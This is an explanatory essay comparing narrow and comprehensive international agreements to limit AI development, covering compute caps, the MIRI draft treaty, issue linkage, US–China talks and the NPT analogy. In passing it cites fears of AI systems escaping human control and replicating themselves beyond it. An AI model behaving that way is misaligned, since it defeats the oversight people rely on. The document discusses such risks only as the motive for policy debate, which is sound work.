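# Narrow versus comprehensive international agreements on limits to AI development

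## What is to be limited, and what the scope of an agreement means

In an international agreement to limit AI development, states promise one another to restrict the training, release or use of certain AI systems. Most proposals come from people who worry that future systems could escape human control, help attackers build weapons or upset the balance between nuclear powers. The United States and China are central to nearly all the proposals because their companies do most of the frontier work.

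Suppose the United States and China are considering a cap on the size of AI training runs. They also disagree about American restrictions on selling AI chips to China, about tariffs, and about Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims and that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. A treaty that covered only training runs would be a narrow agreement, meaning one whose obligations all concern a single subject. A comprehensive agreement, or grand bargain, settles several disputes together, so that a concession on one can be exchanged for a concession on another. For example, the United States might loosen its chip controls in return for a tighter cap.

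### What states could limit

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the model's outputs. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ calculations per second, roughly the rated speed of a high-end AI chip, would take about 127 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips would, in theory, take less than five days.

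A compute cap bans training models with more than a stated amount of compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. This would make it illegal to train a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1. Compute is an attractive measure because developers can calculate the total before a run begins, and because large runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors may be able to find.

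Compute is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a particularly dangerous system, so they set their limit low. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap below the amounts of compute now in common use would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms keep improving what developers can get from the same amount. A fixed cap therefore allows more capable systems each year, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts some research into algorithms.

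A capability limit targets the danger directly by banning the building or release of AI systems that can do specified dangerous things, such as designing a biological weapon, however much compute their training used. Developers usually find out what a model can do by testing it after training, so they may build a banned system before they know it is one. Rival governments would also have to agree on the tests and believe each other's results.

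Limits on use prohibit particular uses of AI without restricting the models themselves. The standard example is a promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A government can make that promise without giving up any chips or training runs, so it sacrifices far less than it would under a compute cap. But the promise does nothing to slow the development of more capable systems. News that two governments have "agreed to limit AI" could refer to either a use limit or a compute cap, which are very different measures.

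### Scope, depth and membership

An agreement's scope is the number of subjects it covers, its depth is how strict its limits are, and its membership is how many states belong to it. These are easy to confuse because people can casually call an agreement "big" for any of the three.

The MIRI draft shows that an agreement with narrow scope can have extreme depth and wide membership. Its obligations concern only the development of AI, but they would forbid training at a scale that developers had already passed. Its intended membership is the whole world, starting from a coalition led by the United States and China. A communiqué in which the same two countries exchanged vague assurances about tariffs, Taiwan, chips and AI would have wide scope, almost no depth and two members. Because "comprehensive" here refers to scope, only the communiqué would qualify, although the MIRI draft would change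 the world much more.

The properties do affect one another. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, a survey of economic research, reports that bargaining costs rise with the number of issues and the number of parties. She uses this to explain why trade agreements among a few countries cover non-trade subjects more often than worldwide ones do. A negotiator who wants many members thus has a reason to keep the list of subjects short. However, the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), required its many participants to accept most of a long list of agreements as a package, including ones on investment and intellectual property.

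Counting the subjects an agreement covers also takes judgment. Rules on chip exports, for example, could count as AI policy or trade policy. In the notes to *Linkages* (2002), Leebron cites the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye for the view that an issue area is a set of issues that governments see as closely interdependent and deal with collectively. On that view, a subject's boundaries depend partly on how governments see the issues, so they can change. Two governments might treat chips and training as a single subject in one decade and as two in another.

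A short agreement can still deal with a major subject. The political scientist Ernst Haas argued in the 1960s that international organisations solve problems better when their tasks are specific, or "separable" from core questions of national power and status, according to a review of his work (Ruggie et al., 2005). A compute cap is specific enough, but it is much more doubtful that it is separable from national power, and drafting alone cannot separate the two.

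### Three senses of keeping an agreement separate

People who want to keep an AI agreement apart from other disputes may want governments to negotiate it alone, without discussing other subjects. They may also want it enforced alone, so that a state which catches another cheating responds only within the agreement, for instance by suspending its own compliance. *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* (Conconi 2001) uses "separation" for a legal rule that forbids states to use sanctions in one area to enforce cooperation in another. The opposite rule, "conditionality", makes cooperation in one area a condition for cooperation in the other.

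But most people probably have in mind insulation, the degree to which an agreement keeps working when its parties quarrel over something else.

An agreement can have one of these qualities and lack the others. For example, two governments might negotiate a compute cap without discussing tariffs or Taiwan, but let either side cut off chip supplies if the other trains a model above the cap. They would have negotiated the cap separately from other issues, but they would enforce it through trade. If a crisis over Taiwan later led one government to send the inspectors home in protest, the agreement would also have lacked insulation from other disputes, even though its text never mentioned Taiwan.

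The reverse can also happen, with governments negotiating subjects together but enforcing the resulting promises separately. One government might offer the other lower tariffs in return for its consent to a cap, and the two might then write these promises into separate treaties, each with its own remedies. How well the cap would hold up in a later trade war depends on what each side still gains from it.

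Existing treaties also mix these qualities. The Montreal Protocol addresses only ozone depletion, but it prohibits its parties from importing certain ozone-depleting substances from states outside it, as Stokke (2001) notes in *The Interplay of International Regimes*. Similarly, the MIRI draft's obligations concern only AI, but the coalition would rely on export controls, economic sanctions and visa bans against states that refused to cooperate.

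Economists call dealing with issues in separate agreements "ringfencing", which *Take one or more at a time?* (Stähler and Vaaßen, 2025) contrasts with issue linkage in a comprehensive agreement. *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022), a master's dissertation, describes a model in which a state that leaves a comprehensive agreement must leave all of it, including the parts that still benefit it, but can leave one ringfenced agreement and stay in the others. If a compute cap is ringfenced from a trade pact, the collapse of the pact therefore doesn't automatically end the cap, although an angry government could still leave both.

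Keeping issues separate takes away some of the stronger party's leverage. The United States opposed China's entry into the world trade system for years, partly, according to Leebron, because China's membership would have prevented the United States from tying trade relations with China to human rights and Taiwan.

### Kinds of linkage

Issue linkage is the general name for joining subjects. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, defines it as a state making its course of action on one issue depend on another state's behaviour in a different issue area. Poast (2013) uses the term more narrowly, to mean discussing two or more issues at the same time in order to settle them together. A government that refused to discuss Taiwan in AI talks but threatened to leave an AI agreement over Taiwan would be engaging in linkage by Stein's definition but not by Poast's.

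Conconi's survey follows the economist Giovanni Maggi in sorting linkage by purpose. In negotiation linkage, governments try to reach a deal by bargaining over several subjects at once and trading concessions across them, as they did in the Uruguay Round. Enforcement linkage is meant to keep a deal in force by punishing a breach on one subject with measures on another. European Union trade policy has something close to this, since the EU gives many developing countries lower tariffs and can withdraw them from a country that violates the international conventions on forced labour. Maggi's scheme also includes participation linkage, in which states threaten sanctions on one subject to make others join an agreement on a different one. The measures against holdouts in the MIRI draft would be an example.

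A side payment is something of value that a party receives, outside the subject of the agreement, in return for its consent. Money would be the simplest way to compensate a state that loses from a cap, but Conconi observes that governments rarely pay one another directly for concessions. Side payments between states therefore tend to take the form of market access, technology or security promises. Side payments of this kind are hard to distinguish from negotiation linkage, and a government that set out to discuss AI alone may end up discussing tariffs because it has nothing else to offer.

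These categories describe what linkage does, but not whether the linked subjects are related. The usual starting point on that question is Haas (1980), *Why Collaborate?*, which studies why nations set up lasting forms of multilateral cooperation. Haas separates tactical linkage, in which a government joins subjects only for leverage, from substantive linkage, in which the subjects belong together because one affects the other. He credits Kenneth Oye with an earlier discussion of both terms.

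Richard Nixon's dealings with Japan are a clear case of tactical linkage. Between 1969 and 1972 his administration got Japan to restrict its textile exports by tying the restrictions to an unrelated issue, the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture then under American occupation. Governments can also choose not to make such links. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, points out that Nixon refused to link security and trade with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, although their exports posed a similar threat to the same American industry and he had similar leverage.

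Substantive links between issues are harder to remove. Chips are linked to a compute cap in this way because the number of chips a country can get largely determines how big a model it can train. Farm tariffs have no such link to the cap, and a negotiator would bring them into the talks only to gain leverage or to offer a concession in return. Taiwan falls in between, because its factories directly affect who gets the chips, but the dispute over its sovereignty long predates modern AI and would exist without it.

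Haas thought these judgements rest on knowledge. Governments redefine what counts as a single issue as they learn more and revise their aims, and they may disagree about it. Haas saw the package in the law of the sea negotiations as "premature". He thought weaker states had assembled it as a bargaining strategy, from concerns with little in common except the ocean. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes this verdict and rejects it as plainly wrong.

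Stokke identified a further problem in a similar classification. The political scientist Oran Young had distinguished "functional" linkages, where the operation of one set of international rules influences the effectiveness of another, from "political" ones, where governments decide to treat both as parts of a larger whole. Stokke objected that the political category lumped together sensible responses to a real connection and couplings of mere convenience. The same problem would arise with AI if China asked for relief from chip controls in exchange for accepting a compute cap, because the connection would be real and the request would also be good bargaining. Whether the request was labelled "tactical" or "substantive", the connection would still exist and the United States could still refuse.

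As far as current sources show, no international agreement caps AI training. Finke, writing in 2026, still treats such an agreement as hypothetical, and the United States and China have held talks on AI without agreeing on a cap. There are three main positions on what should come next. Some people favour a narrow agreement kept separate from other disputes, some favour a wider bargain that includes chips, trade or Taiwan, and others oppose binding limits of either kind for now.

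## The case for a narrow agreement kept apart from other disputes

The argument for a narrow agreement starts from the fact that two governments can be rivals on nearly everything and still face the same danger. If an AI system that nobody controls would harm both the United States and China, both have a reason to prevent one, whether or not they trust each other. Talks about that danger alone need the consent of fewer people, so they should finish sooner. Once the agreement is in force, a quarrel over tariffs gives neither government grounds to stop complying.

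### Agreement between enemies

Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, made a classic version of this argument in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), a book about the nuclear age. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2019) quotes their premise that "our military relation with potential enemies is not one of pure conflict and opposition." For example, an accidental nuclear war would have been a disaster for both Washington and Moscow, so each could gain from a measure that made such a war less likely, even if the measure also helped the other side and both kept arming.

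*The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same period, makes the point using game theory. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to negotiate about. Military preparations are different because some outcomes are worse for both sides. Enemies can therefore work together to make war less likely, to limit a war that breaks out, or to reduce the costs and risks of preparing for one. The article also warns that arms control may not reduce the level of armament. A government can thus accept that it shares some interests with its enemies and still want only modest precautions against accidents.

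Several writers now make a similar argument about AI. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) point out that one person in any country could use an AI model to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that the major powers trust each other so little that one could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

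At least one China hawk has become open to a treaty for a different reason. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports that Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst, thinks the United States can safely be cautious with its most powerful models only if China doesn't exploit the delay. Harris sees two ways to prevent this, either an enforceable treaty or a campaign to disrupt Chinese AI development by means short of open war. He takes the treaty seriously, although he thinks verifying it would be "very hard".

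### Fewer subjects and fewer vetoes

Each added subject brings in more officials, companies and legislators who can block a deal. Suppose negotiators have a 70% chance of settling each of four subjects: AI, chips, tariffs and Taiwan. If a deal requires all four, and success on one has no effect on the others, the chance of a deal is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. A deal on AI alone would have a 70% chance. This calculation is weakest in assuming that the subjects don't affect one another, since a concession on chips might make the AI terms acceptable.

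The first official US–Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, illustrate how a second subject can get in the way. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who were more involved in foreign policy and chip controls. Knight and Singer blame this mismatch for the talks' failure. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls for the Biden administration, had a similar worry about new talks in 2026. According to the news site Domino Theory, he thinks China sees the American wish to talk as a chance to extract concessions that would help it catch up. If negotiators rule out chips from the start, neither side can hold up the safety talks in the hope of a better offer on chips.

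A narrow agreement also changes what counts as a breach. If a package deal covers both trade and a compute cap, a government that raises tariffs may be breaching it, and its partner could respond by training a model above the cap. If the treaty covers only AI, the tariff doesn't breach it, and a partner that exceeded the cap in response would be the one in violation. A government that left the treaty over the tariff couldn't claim that the other side had broken it first.

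### Who wants separate talks

Support for separate talks is more common than support for limits. In May 2026, days after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the news agency AFP that keeping thorny issues such as exports of high-end American chips for separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", as TAG24 reported in *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sun did not want a short agenda, though, and expected the talks to cover more topics than in 2024, including the effect of AI on youth employment.

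Sun's colleague Xiao Qian would narrow the subject further. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes her as calling a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries "unrealistic". She would start with exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, crisis simulations, shared terminology and channels for communicating about incidents. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she argues that such practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

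Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wants a narrow scope centred on high-risk matters such as cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous systems. But the same newsletter reports her warning that governments should not use AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services. A strict compute cap would restrict civilian AI by design, so her support for a narrow agenda doesn't imply support for such a cap.

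Knight and Singer call for a "narrow, stable conversation" that is "divorced from the ups and downs" of the wider relationship. They propose that the two countries discuss how to run safety tests and build safeguards but keep specific tactics and sensitive results private. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but follow shared safety standards. They say their strategy does not mean slowing innovation.

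In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no company or country can slow things down alone. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for pacing progress across the frontier, according to Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not call for a pause. Their request is limited to one subject and leaves open what governments might later trade for a slowdown.

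Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, set out a three-part plan in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It calls for outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, without halting training. He also wants to keep restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This is a harsher separation than Sun's, which would move chips to another meeting where China could still press for them.

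### One subject with severe limits

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025 is the most detailed proposal confined to AI. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. They think that could take decades.

| Activity | Rule | How members would check |
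|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Monitoring how owners use their chips |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Inspecting the training methods |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval | No monitoring |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in monitored facilities | Supply-chain records, power use, intelligence and inspections |
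| Research towards superintelligence, or research that would undermine verification | Restricted | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence |

An H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia makes for data centres, and an H100-equivalent is hardware with the same computing power as one H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many organisations far smaller than the leading AI companies.

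The training thresholds help explain the chip rule. Training runs need approval from 10²² FLOP and are prohibited from 10²⁴. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations per second, the largest unmonitored cluster, of sixteen chips, would in theory take about a week to reach the first threshold and about two years to reach the second. A thousand hidden chips could reach the second in less than two weeks, which is why the coalition would search for existing chips as well as track new ones.

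Better algorithms would erode the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that takes 27 times as much today. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the required compute by a factor of about seven. To catch forbidden research, inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

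An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. They could add others, but a small council would make the rules easier to change. The draft aims at worldwide membership because Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last only six months before a Chinese company caught up. A US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else did. Members would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure to encourage them to join. If sanctions failed to stop a holdout, members could try to disrupt its projects.

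The draft would let people continue to use existing AI models, but it would put inspectors in data centres and forbid some scientific research. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information through verification and impose costs on industry and financial markets. These drawbacks weaken the argument about vetoes, because chip companies, armed forces, universities and investors would all have reasons to fight the treaty even though it covered only one subject.

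### Starting with small steps

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept their draft agreement. They therefore propose reaching it in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and transparency and adding more demanding commitments as political will grows. They say that arms control agreements have usually developed this way, and that governments could act at once without agreeing on the final limits.

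Xiao's channels for communicating about incidents would suit an early stage, because they would take little to set up and could keep a malfunction from being mistaken for an attack. Sun would build on what Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, the former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan calls this the two governments' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI (Sullivan, 2026). Sun wants to bring other nuclear powers into this consensus and work out more detailed ways to assess and control the risks.

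People who favor a staged approach disagree about when the slowdown should come. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, also describes a path from voluntary pledges by AI companies to binding rules and an international enforcement body. But it treats a slowdown as the immediate goal, to allow time to build verification, independent testing and incident monitoring. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the tools first. A government that distrusts its rival would probably prefer that order, since it could hardly slow down without a way to check that the rival had too.

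Building the tools first could be very risky, for reasons MIRI gives in its own argument against waiting. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to spread and become harder to find, and they fear that states will build secret facilities once they recognise what superintelligence could do for them. If someone trains a dangerous model in the meantime, governments will have to control its use as well as further training. Governments might also never go beyond the early steps. Two governments could run an incident-reporting channel for years without committing to a cap, while their companies trained ever larger models.

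### Whether the loser would sign

A state that would lose from a limit has no obvious reason to accept it, and a narrow agreement offers little compensation. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

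Who loses depends on how the limit works. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%, according to The Korea Times. If both slowed down in proportion, China would be agreeing to stay behind. Amodei hopes to gain time without sacrificing the American lead, which is close to the outcome Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject. A fixed ceiling like MIRI's would hurt the United States more, because its extra chips would be of little use for training new models, though it would keep its existing models and have more chips to run them on.

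Defenders of a narrow agreement reply that both countries lose if an AI system escapes control, and that this loss would dwarf any change in their ranking. A simple calculation shows what the reply requires. Let *p* be a government's estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the race continues, *q* its estimate under the limit, *D* the damage from a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the limit to that government. It gains from signing if

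(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *D* is 100 and *C* is 4. A government that thinks the limit would cut the risk from 10% to 2% expects to avoid 8 units of damage, which is more than *C*, so it should sign. One that thinks the limit would cut the risk from 3% to 1% expects to avoid only 2, so it should refuse. Both governments face the same danger, but each acts on its own estimate of it. The possibility of cheating raises *q*, so poor verification can make even a worried government refuse.

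China's estimate is hard to judge from outside. Chinese authorities published an updated safety framework in September 2025 that warns of AI replicating itself beyond human control, but Knight and Singer find that China still has more talk about AI risks than concrete policy. Chinese researchers are paying more attention. Their monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in a column in Jewish World Review.

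The reaction to Amodei's essay was less encouraging. Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* that the state-run *China Daily* described the American executives' call to slow down as partly an attempt to "blunt China's AI advance". The same newspaper supported cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone. Chinese officials could believe in the danger and still suspect that a particular American proposal was a trick. Falcucci's letter to *The Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, suggests talking less about China as a threat and more about what everyone stands to lose.

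American behaviour is also ambiguous. In 2026 the US government kept powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI off the market while it assessed them, which suggests concern about what they could do. But TAG24 reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim of the new dialogue with China as keeping such models away from "non-state actors". Two governments that fear hackers and terrorists have good reason to guard their models and share warnings, but much less reason to stop training larger ones, since each may trust its own companies and armed forces to use them.

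A government might accept limits even if it doesn't fear that AI will escape human control. Scher and colleagues note that a halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability, and Harris wants a treaty mainly because he fears cyberweapons in the hands of hostile states. These motives make the case for a narrow agreement depend less on a shared belief in catastrophe and more on verification, because a government that fears its rival will worry about secret training.

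Robert Wright doubts that a self-contained deal could provide enough reassurance. He argues in *NonZero* that "surgical collaboration" won't keep countries secure as AI advances, and that deep economic, cultural and scientific engagement would give each side an informal view of what the other was doing. If only one government fears an uncontrolled system enough to accept a limit, it may also have to make the limit worthwhile for the other. It would have little to offer if the negotiations excluded chips, trade and Taiwan.

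## The case for a wider bargain

Supporters of a wider bargain want to compensate a government for accepting a limit that would otherwise harm its interests too much. The compensation could be chips, market access or a security promise.

### Why the loser needs compensation

A side payment worth *S* adds to what a government gains by avoiding damage, so the condition for signing becomes

(*p* − *q*) × *D* + *S* > *C*.

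In the earlier example, the government that expected to avoid only 2 units of damage, at a cost of 4, would now sign in return for a payment worth more than 2. If its rival expects to avoid 8 units at the same cost, the rival gains 4 from the agreement and still benefits after making any payment that costs it less than 4. The easiest payments to agree on are worth more to the receiver than they cost the giver, and negotiators are more likely to find such payments if they can also bargain over issues other than AI.

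China is the usual candidate for compensation because it is behind. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, though other estimates are nearer five times. It also finds that the best Chinese models score about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" during a slowdown.

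A freeze would also deprive China of any gains it expects to make later. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* notes that China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. A government that expects its position to improve will want compensation for those future gains as well as for its present position.

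Compensation might also ease the suspicion, voiced in *China Daily*, that the slowdown is a trap. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua made a similar charge in the state-run *Global Times*, according to *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A concession that required the United States to give up something of value would answer this suspicion better than another speech about shared danger.

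A time limit might reduce the concessions needed to secure an agreement. Finke notes that under most proposals to limit AI, the agreement would eventually end, because broad restrictions also give up the benefits of AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises one example, "Plan A" from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The country in second place could use those five years to build chips and power stations. But that would make the pause harder to police, since a country with more compute could secretly catch up with the frontier sooner.

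The United States might not need to offer China anything for its consent to limits on AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice its current gap, if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less to copy, so they would probably slow down too. If that is right, the United States should offer less for an agreement than it would if China were ready to overtake it. It might still want an agreement, because a slowdown alone wouldn't give it the right to inspect Chinese data centres.

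### What each side would give and get

The simplest trade is "chips for safety", in which the United States eases its export controls and China commits to stronger safety measures. Singer (2026) rejects this trade in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, suggests that US–China talks on highly capable AI could include a smaller concession, looser controls on hardware for inference (running a model after training). China could then use AI more widely, with less direct help in training bigger models. However, the essay notes that reasoning systems and AI agents depend on inference, so the concession would still have military and commercial value. Allowing China more chips in return for a limit on AI development could also weaken that limit.

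Access to models may be easier to trade. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, observes that American companies such as Airbnb use Chinese models, while Chinese researchers reach American ones through overseas proxies. Both governments are moving towards bans. MacCarthy proposes that independent auditors test models from either country for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Each country would accept common tests in return for keeping access to the other's certified models. Neither would give up much, but the agreement would only secure safety testing, which is far weaker than a cap on training.

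Some proposals offer a share in the gains from AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if development continues, and the United States accepts limits that apply mostly to itself. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or direct economic benefits. The United States would then be compensating China while accepting the stricter limits itself. Compensation therefore appears to depend on who can make refusal dangerous, as well as on who gives up more.

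Amodei proposed a very different exchange in a late-2024 essay quoted in The Cairo Review. A coalition of democracies would first gain a clear lead, partly by blocking its adversaries' access to chips. It would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, until even its adversaries preferred to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". China would be accepting second place in return for these benefits. Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse permanent second place, and Amodei's terms would be attractive only if China had already concluded that it couldn't win.

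Few people propose a full grand bargain. Patrick Dugan, an independent AI researcher, comes close in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit. Here’s How*. He wants Trump and Xi to "come to terms about Taiwan exports, geopolitical balance", fund a joint task force against rogue AI and cyberterrorism, and agree on a safety pledge for AI research that improves itself. He doesn't say how much either side should concede on any of these.

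Others use similar language for a narrower deal. In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), the safety researcher Jason Hausenloy calls for a "grand AI deal" but says it "must stay focused on superintelligence". He would rely on the shared danger to motivate China, backed by the threat of American cyberattacks on data centres that break the rules. Trump said in November 2026 that he was discussing "a very comprehensive deal with China", according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China*. He gave no terms, so it is unclear whether the deal would include limits on AI.

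Security assurances are the vaguest part of these proposals, although they may matter most. A government that accepts a limit while it is behind may fear that its rival will use the lead to disarm it. The Cairo Review warns that China might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies, using chips made there, were close to a decisive advantage. The United States could promise not to use AI against China's nuclear forces, but China would have trouble verifying this. Neither Dugan's "geopolitical balance" nor a general statement of peaceful intent would solve this problem.

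### Chips for Peace and the nuclear bargain

The most developed package is an early one. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group of states bound by three commitments:

- Members would regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes.
- The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
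- Members would work together to keep dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

The benefits would compensate members for following the rules. They could include subsidised use of AI models, computing capacity to run them, help adapting them to local needs, and cash. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. All three commitments concern AI, so the package is less comprehensive than one that also covered tariffs or Taiwan, but it still trades economic benefits for restraint.

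Two works develop parts of this idea. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a Secure Chips Agreement whose members could withhold the best chips from any country that set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends shared AI resources as an incentive for states that are not at the frontier. It also cites an argument that sharing could appeal to the leading states by increasing their global market share. If so, sharing would cost them little and might even make them money.

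O'Keefe's model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. The treaty gives special status to the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to help one another obtain it. Under Article VI, all members must also pursue negotiations in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

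The NPT's bargain is an appealing model for AI because a few states have the technology, many others want its benefits, and the leaders control a scarce input. O'Keefe compares advanced chips to highly enriched uranium for this reason, although he concedes that chips have far more harmless uses. The NPT's record adds to the appeal, since nearly every country has joined and only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

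But the nuclear states kept their side of the bargain less fully than the others did. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, yet all five recognised nuclear states still have them. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states gave up the leverage of a future renewal vote. As part of the arrangement, members backed a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. No such zone exists, and a dispute over it prevented agreement at the treaty's 2015 review conference. In 2017, frustration with slow disarmament led 122 states to vote for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

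Access to technology also caused disputes. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict exports, and developing countries complained that these restrictions eroded their rights under Article IV of the NPT. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, giving it access to nuclear trade that other countries had renounced nuclear weapons to get.

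O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in the Global South think past benefit-sharing programmes fell short, and says poorer states should help design the new ones. He also worries that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep its chips or copies of the models. That risk favours benefits that members receive gradually and can lose if they cheat. A provider can cut off access to a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a chip or a downloaded copy.

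The nuclear comparison is weakest for China. China is one of the five states allowed nuclear weapons under the NPT, and it has no obvious reason to accept the role of a non-nuclear state in an AI treaty. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join. His package is better suited to bringing in countries with little frontier AI than to setting terms between the two leading AI powers.

### What China asks for

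China's own programme also links safety to access, but it treats access as a right. The Chinese government said in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also opposed exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral coercion to disrupt the AI supply chain, an obvious reference to American chip controls.

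The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025, covers risk assessment and safety standards alongside computing infrastructure, data, open-source technology and help for developing countries. It makes the United Nations the main channel for closing the gap between rich and poor countries. The United States would find it harder to set the terms there, where every country has a seat, than in a coalition of its allies. China has also created its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was founded on 29 July 2026, according to The Brussels Times.

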